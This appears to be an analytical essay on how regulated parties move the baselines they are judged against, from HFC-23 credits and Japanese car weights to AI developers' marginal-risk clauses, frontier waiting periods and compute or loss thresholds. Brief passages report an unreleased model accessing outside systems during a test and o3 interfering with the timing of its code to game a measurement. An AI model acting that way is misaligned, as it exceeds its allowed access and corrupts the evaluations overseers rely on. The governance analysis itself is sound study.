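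The European Union went further and barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. In 2016, governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment requires countries that join it to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production as far as practicable. A factory that must destroy its waste gas without earning credits has an incentive to generate less of it.

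### Cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy standards depend on a car's weight, so a carmaker can change the standard a car has to meet by changing its weight. For many years, the standard fell in steps as weight increased. Under the targets for 2010, a gasoline car weighing 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16.0 kilometers per liter, while one weighing 1,266 kilograms had to travel only 13.0. A carmaker could therefore lower the target for a 1,265-kilogram car by 19% by adding one kilogram.

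The carmaker moves this baseline by changing the car's actual weight, much as the plant owner does by installing a wasteful furnace. An inspector who weighs the car will therefore find nothing wrong.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for this response in official data on the cars sold in Japan between 2001 and 2013. Their method, known as bunching analysis, works in three steps:

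1. Count how many models there are at each weight.
2. Use the weights far from any threshold to estimate what a smooth distribution would look like without the steps.
3. Compare the two. If carmakers add weight to reach an easier standard, there will be too many models just above each threshold and too few below it.

They found large clusters of cars just above the weight thresholds, and estimate that carmakers made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by an average of 110 kilograms. That is far more than the single kilogram in the example, so some carmakers must have thought it worthwhile to add a lot of weight to a car to reach the next step.

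The strongest evidence is that the clusters moved to the new thresholds when the government changed the standards during the period. If the clusters had reflected a popular engine size or some feature of the factories, they should have stayed where they were.

The extra weight worked against the policy, because heavier cars use more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Defenders of weight-based standards usually argue that a single standard for all cars would be cheap for makers of small cars to meet and very expensive for makers of large ones. Ito and Sallee accept that adjusting the standard for weight can spread costs more evenly, but they argue that letting companies trade compliance credits could do the same without rewarding anyone for adding weight.

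Japan's fuel-economy standards for 2030 replace the weight-class steps with a smooth curve. A carmaker can no longer get a much looser target by adding just enough weight to cross a threshold, but each added kilogram still loosens the target slightly. The change also makes it harder to detect carmakers adding weight to get looser targets, because bunching analysis relies on thresholds.

### Intent in a few cases, extent in many

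FERC's files contain evidence of motive, which meter readings could not have provided. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked their consultants whether the plan was legitimate. The mill also commissioned a paper on how facilities that draw almost nothing from the grid could collect full payment. Without such records, a week of high grid use might have looked like generator trouble. The grid operator didn't know how the mill had produced its July baseline, so when Rumford's generator did fail in November 2007, the operator told the mill to restore that baseline.

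Enforcement files cover only the cases that somebody noticed and pursued. The New England investigation led to four orders, against two mills, one consulting firm and its managing member. We can't tell from these orders how many other customers inflated their baselines without getting caught, or how many never tried. Chen and Kleit's statistical study of demand response suggests a wider pattern, but it can't show which customers acted on purpose.

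The Japanese data, by contrast, cover the whole market, so they support an estimate of how common the response was, but they don't show why any carmaker chose a particular weight. The clusters could include both a company that added heavy parts solely to reach an easier standard and one that chose the heavier of two designs it already liked. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator deciding whether to change a standard, since the car is heavier in both cases.

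The Russian and European evidence falls in between. Schneider and Kollmuss covered every project of the relevant type in Russia, which avoided the selection problem of enforcement files, but there were very few projects. The Joint Research Centre had more data sets and could compare declared values directly with measured ones. Its figures show the size of the gap but not what the carmakers intended.

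The two kinds of evidence also differ because of what the law prohibits. In Lincoln's case, FERC held that it didn't have to foresee and ban every method of deception, since American law prohibits market manipulation in general. FERC could therefore pursue companies for conduct that the program's manual didn't forbid, but it had to show that they acted knowingly. In Japan, making a car heavier to qualify for an easier standard was legal, so enforcement agencies had nothing to investigate and a count of penalties would not have included it.

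## AI safety rules that measure a model against other models

European carmakers could raise the starting point for their own later targets by getting poor test results. AI developers may be able to do something similar, because some of their safety rules depend on which models are already available. Under a marginal-risk clause, a model is assessed by how much it adds to the risk that available models already pose. If a rival has released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less risk than the first did, and the clause may allow its developer to use weaker safeguards.

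Developers write many of these rules themselves, in published frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards each ability requires.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that create new risks of severe harm, such as biological and chemical ones. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

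- It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The baseline is the risk the world faces once the rival's model is released. The rival changes that risk, but OpenAI decides whether the change is large enough to matter and whether it has met its own conditions. This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the company still applying its framework to a new model in September 2026, though by then it was preparing a replacement, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

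Anthropic's October 2024 policy stated the marginal-risk argument. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. Since version 3.0, the company has also published regular risk reports. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's detailed review, these reports should be candid about models that pose a serious absolute risk but add little to the risk from other models.

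Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, starts from the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. The February 2025 version warned that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. That made other companies' safeguards the baseline, and Google would have judged whether they were similar enough. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the current version still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

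Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a developer that signs the code does not need independent outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer picks the reference model, but that model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well, which favors its own earlier models. The new model may not score higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, beyond a negligible margin of error, or differ from it in any known way that would raise the risk.

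A developer can therefore create its own reference by releasing a model and assessing it fully. The code limits this risk by requiring a new assessment for any model that is noticeably more capable than the reference.

### The case for counting only added risk

Safeguards on one model may do little if an equally capable model is available without them. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 900. If there is no alternative, those 900 get no help. But if 850 of them switch to an equally capable free model without safeguards, the first model's safeguards prevent only 50 cases of misuse. They may still turn away just as many biologists with legitimate questions.

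This reasoning works best when anyone can download the rival model, because nobody can then withdraw it. A company that runs its model on its own servers could add safeguards next month, and the 850 people would have no alternative. OpenAI's four conditions don't include restoring its requirements if that happens.

Another argument for conditional commitments is honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI prefers a company that admits its constraints to one that keeps commitments on paper that it won't follow. A developer under heavy competitive pressure might abandon a strict promise entirely, whereas a conditional clause at least sets out how the developer should loosen its commitment. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's less binding policy as an excuse to weaken theirs.

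### Ten small additions

Each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a rule lets every model add up to 5% to the existing risk. After ten releases, the risk can reach 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times the original level, without any developer breaking the rule. Fifteen releases could more than double it. If the rule compared every model with the original level instead, the ten releases together could add only 5%. Limits on each round of language-model training have the same weakness when engineers keep resetting the reference point.

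If five developers each release two models, each developer's models account for only about 20% of the growth in the baseline. A developer gains little by releasing a model just to raise the baseline, since the looser limit would also apply to its four rivals. But the baseline still rises, because all five have commercial reasons to release models.

OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" increase in the overall risk, without giving a figure like 5%. It leaves open whether several adjustments, each too small to be meaningful, could add up to a meaningful increase. Reporting the absolute risk alongside the marginal increase would expose the problem. In the example, every marginal report would show a 5% increase, but the tenth absolute report would show a risk 63% above the starting level.

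Marginal risk also depends on the order in which developers release their models. If two developers release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that its model adds almost no risk beyond what the other already poses. Neither would then have to use strong safeguards, although the danger would disappear if both did. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it.

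OpenAI's last condition requires a developer to stay more protective than the rival it cites, so the developer can approach the weakest safeguards on the market but can't fall below them. If companies followed this rule, the lowest standard would fall only when a company that didn't follow it weakened its safeguards. The companies that did follow it could still end up just above the lowest standard, which would be a large retreat for those that started with some of the strongest safeguards.

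Developers also influence one another's safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, tries to start a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take more interest in that practice. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. If he is right about both, a leading developer affects its own baseline by influencing its rivals. A strong release may push a rival to rush out a model with weak safeguards, and a marginal-risk clause could then let the leader relax its own safeguards. Nothing suggests that any company has planned this, and it would be costly because the rival would also take customers.

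### What developers have done

The use of an adjustment clause would be easiest to detect at OpenAI, which has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. But a developer can also change its requirements without invoking the clause, by rewriting its framework. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own since May 2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The number of revisions doesn't show whether a company is tightening or loosening its thresholds, but the revisions do show that the company can change them when it chooses.

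Some of OpenAI's recent decisions were more cautious. In August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek reported. In September, it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the framework, the first of its models to reach that level, and said it needed stronger safeguards. These decisions show that a company can apply demanding rules while rivals are competing with it, but not what it would do if a rival released an equal model without safeguards.

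### A wait for much stronger models

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a rule that uses a different kind of comparison to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

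*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes in full the sentence that defines the wait. That sentence doesn't specify which model the new one has to surpass. It could be the developer's previous model, the last model that triggered a wait, or the best model from any company.

Imagine an agreed capability scale on which "significantly greater" means at least 10 points. A developer has a model at 100, which has already completed a wait, and improves it in steps of 8:

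| New model's score | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the last model that triggered a wait |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 8 points more, no wait | 8 points more, no wait |
| 116 | 8 points more, no wait | 16 points more, wait |
| 124 | 8 points more, no wait | 8 points more, no wait |
| 132 | 8 points more, no wait | 16 points more, wait |

If the rule compares each model only with the previous one, the developer gains 32 points without ever waiting. Each release raises the baseline, much as an agent's earlier damage becomes part of a stepwise baseline. If the baseline instead stays fixed until the developer waits, small steps add up and eventually trigger a wait.

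A baseline set by the whole industry would have another weakness. If a rival already has a model at 130, a developer that jumps from 100 to 132 is only 2 points ahead of the best available model, so it doesn't have to wait, even though its researchers are about to get a much stronger assistant.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The rule sets no minimum size for an advance, so splitting an improvement into smaller steps doesn't avoid the wait. If the frontier means Anthropic's own best model, four steps of 8 points would bring four waits, or 56 days, while a single jump of 32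 points would bring one wait of 14 days. The rule therefore gives the company some reason to save up improvements and make larger jumps, which may be harder to oversee. This incentive is weak with a 14-day wait but would be stronger with a 90-day one.

Even if nobody evades the wait, it may not slow AI development much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers carried on with the best model they already had, which was only slightly weaker. Häggström reached 84 days for Anthropic's version by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits. Both estimates depend on guesses about how AI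 development will go, but in both the delay is months at most, whereas Amodei had argued in his earlier essay for gaining a year or two.

Gould and Bostock's explanation is also relevant to small steps, because a developer that can use the 108-point model immediately has most of the benefit of the 116-point model while waiting for it. A better baseline would make the wait harder to avoid, but the developer would still have most of that benefit in the meantime.

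### Fixed thresholds go out of date

A fixed threshold avoids these comparisons, so a developer cannot change it by releasing a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶.

But the thresholds track capability less well as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, well under both thresholds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold can also become too strict as ordinary developers gain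 access to more computing power and train unremarkable models above it.

Kaplan was replying to a proposal for a threshold based on results instead of effort. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.) Developers couldn't get around this limit with more efficient training, as they can with a compute limit, because more efficient training lowers the loss. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The limit would then move when safety research succeeded,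 regardless of what rivals released.

The same loss can mean different things at different companies. Developers usually calculate it per token (a word fragment), and Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens, its loss is 0.8 per token. If the other splits it into 200, its loss is 0.5 per token, which looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

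Developers could also falsify the result. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They think auditors would have to read the training code and data and try to draw out hidden abilities. In these cases the developer distorts the measurement without moving the limit, as o3 did when it interfered with the timing of its code.

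A limit on pretraining also leaves the rest of training unrestricted. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and give them time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues think further reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

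The better methods would accumulate unused. If developers later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because even a temporary delay provides extra time, but they would like it much more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

Choosing the number is harder when progress is uneven. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (lower is better). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, OpenAI's models would take about eleven months to cross Pachocki's range. At the recent rate, they would take about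 seven weeks, less than the shortest wait in Amodei's proposal.

Developers that reached a common limit this quickly would be under pressure to declare the safety milestone met. Larsen and colleagues observe that Pachocki doesn't specify who would decide whether it had been met, and their support for the proposal assumes that a reasonable third party would. If each company judged its own progress, it could still move its own limit, even though that limit would no longer depend on rivals' models.
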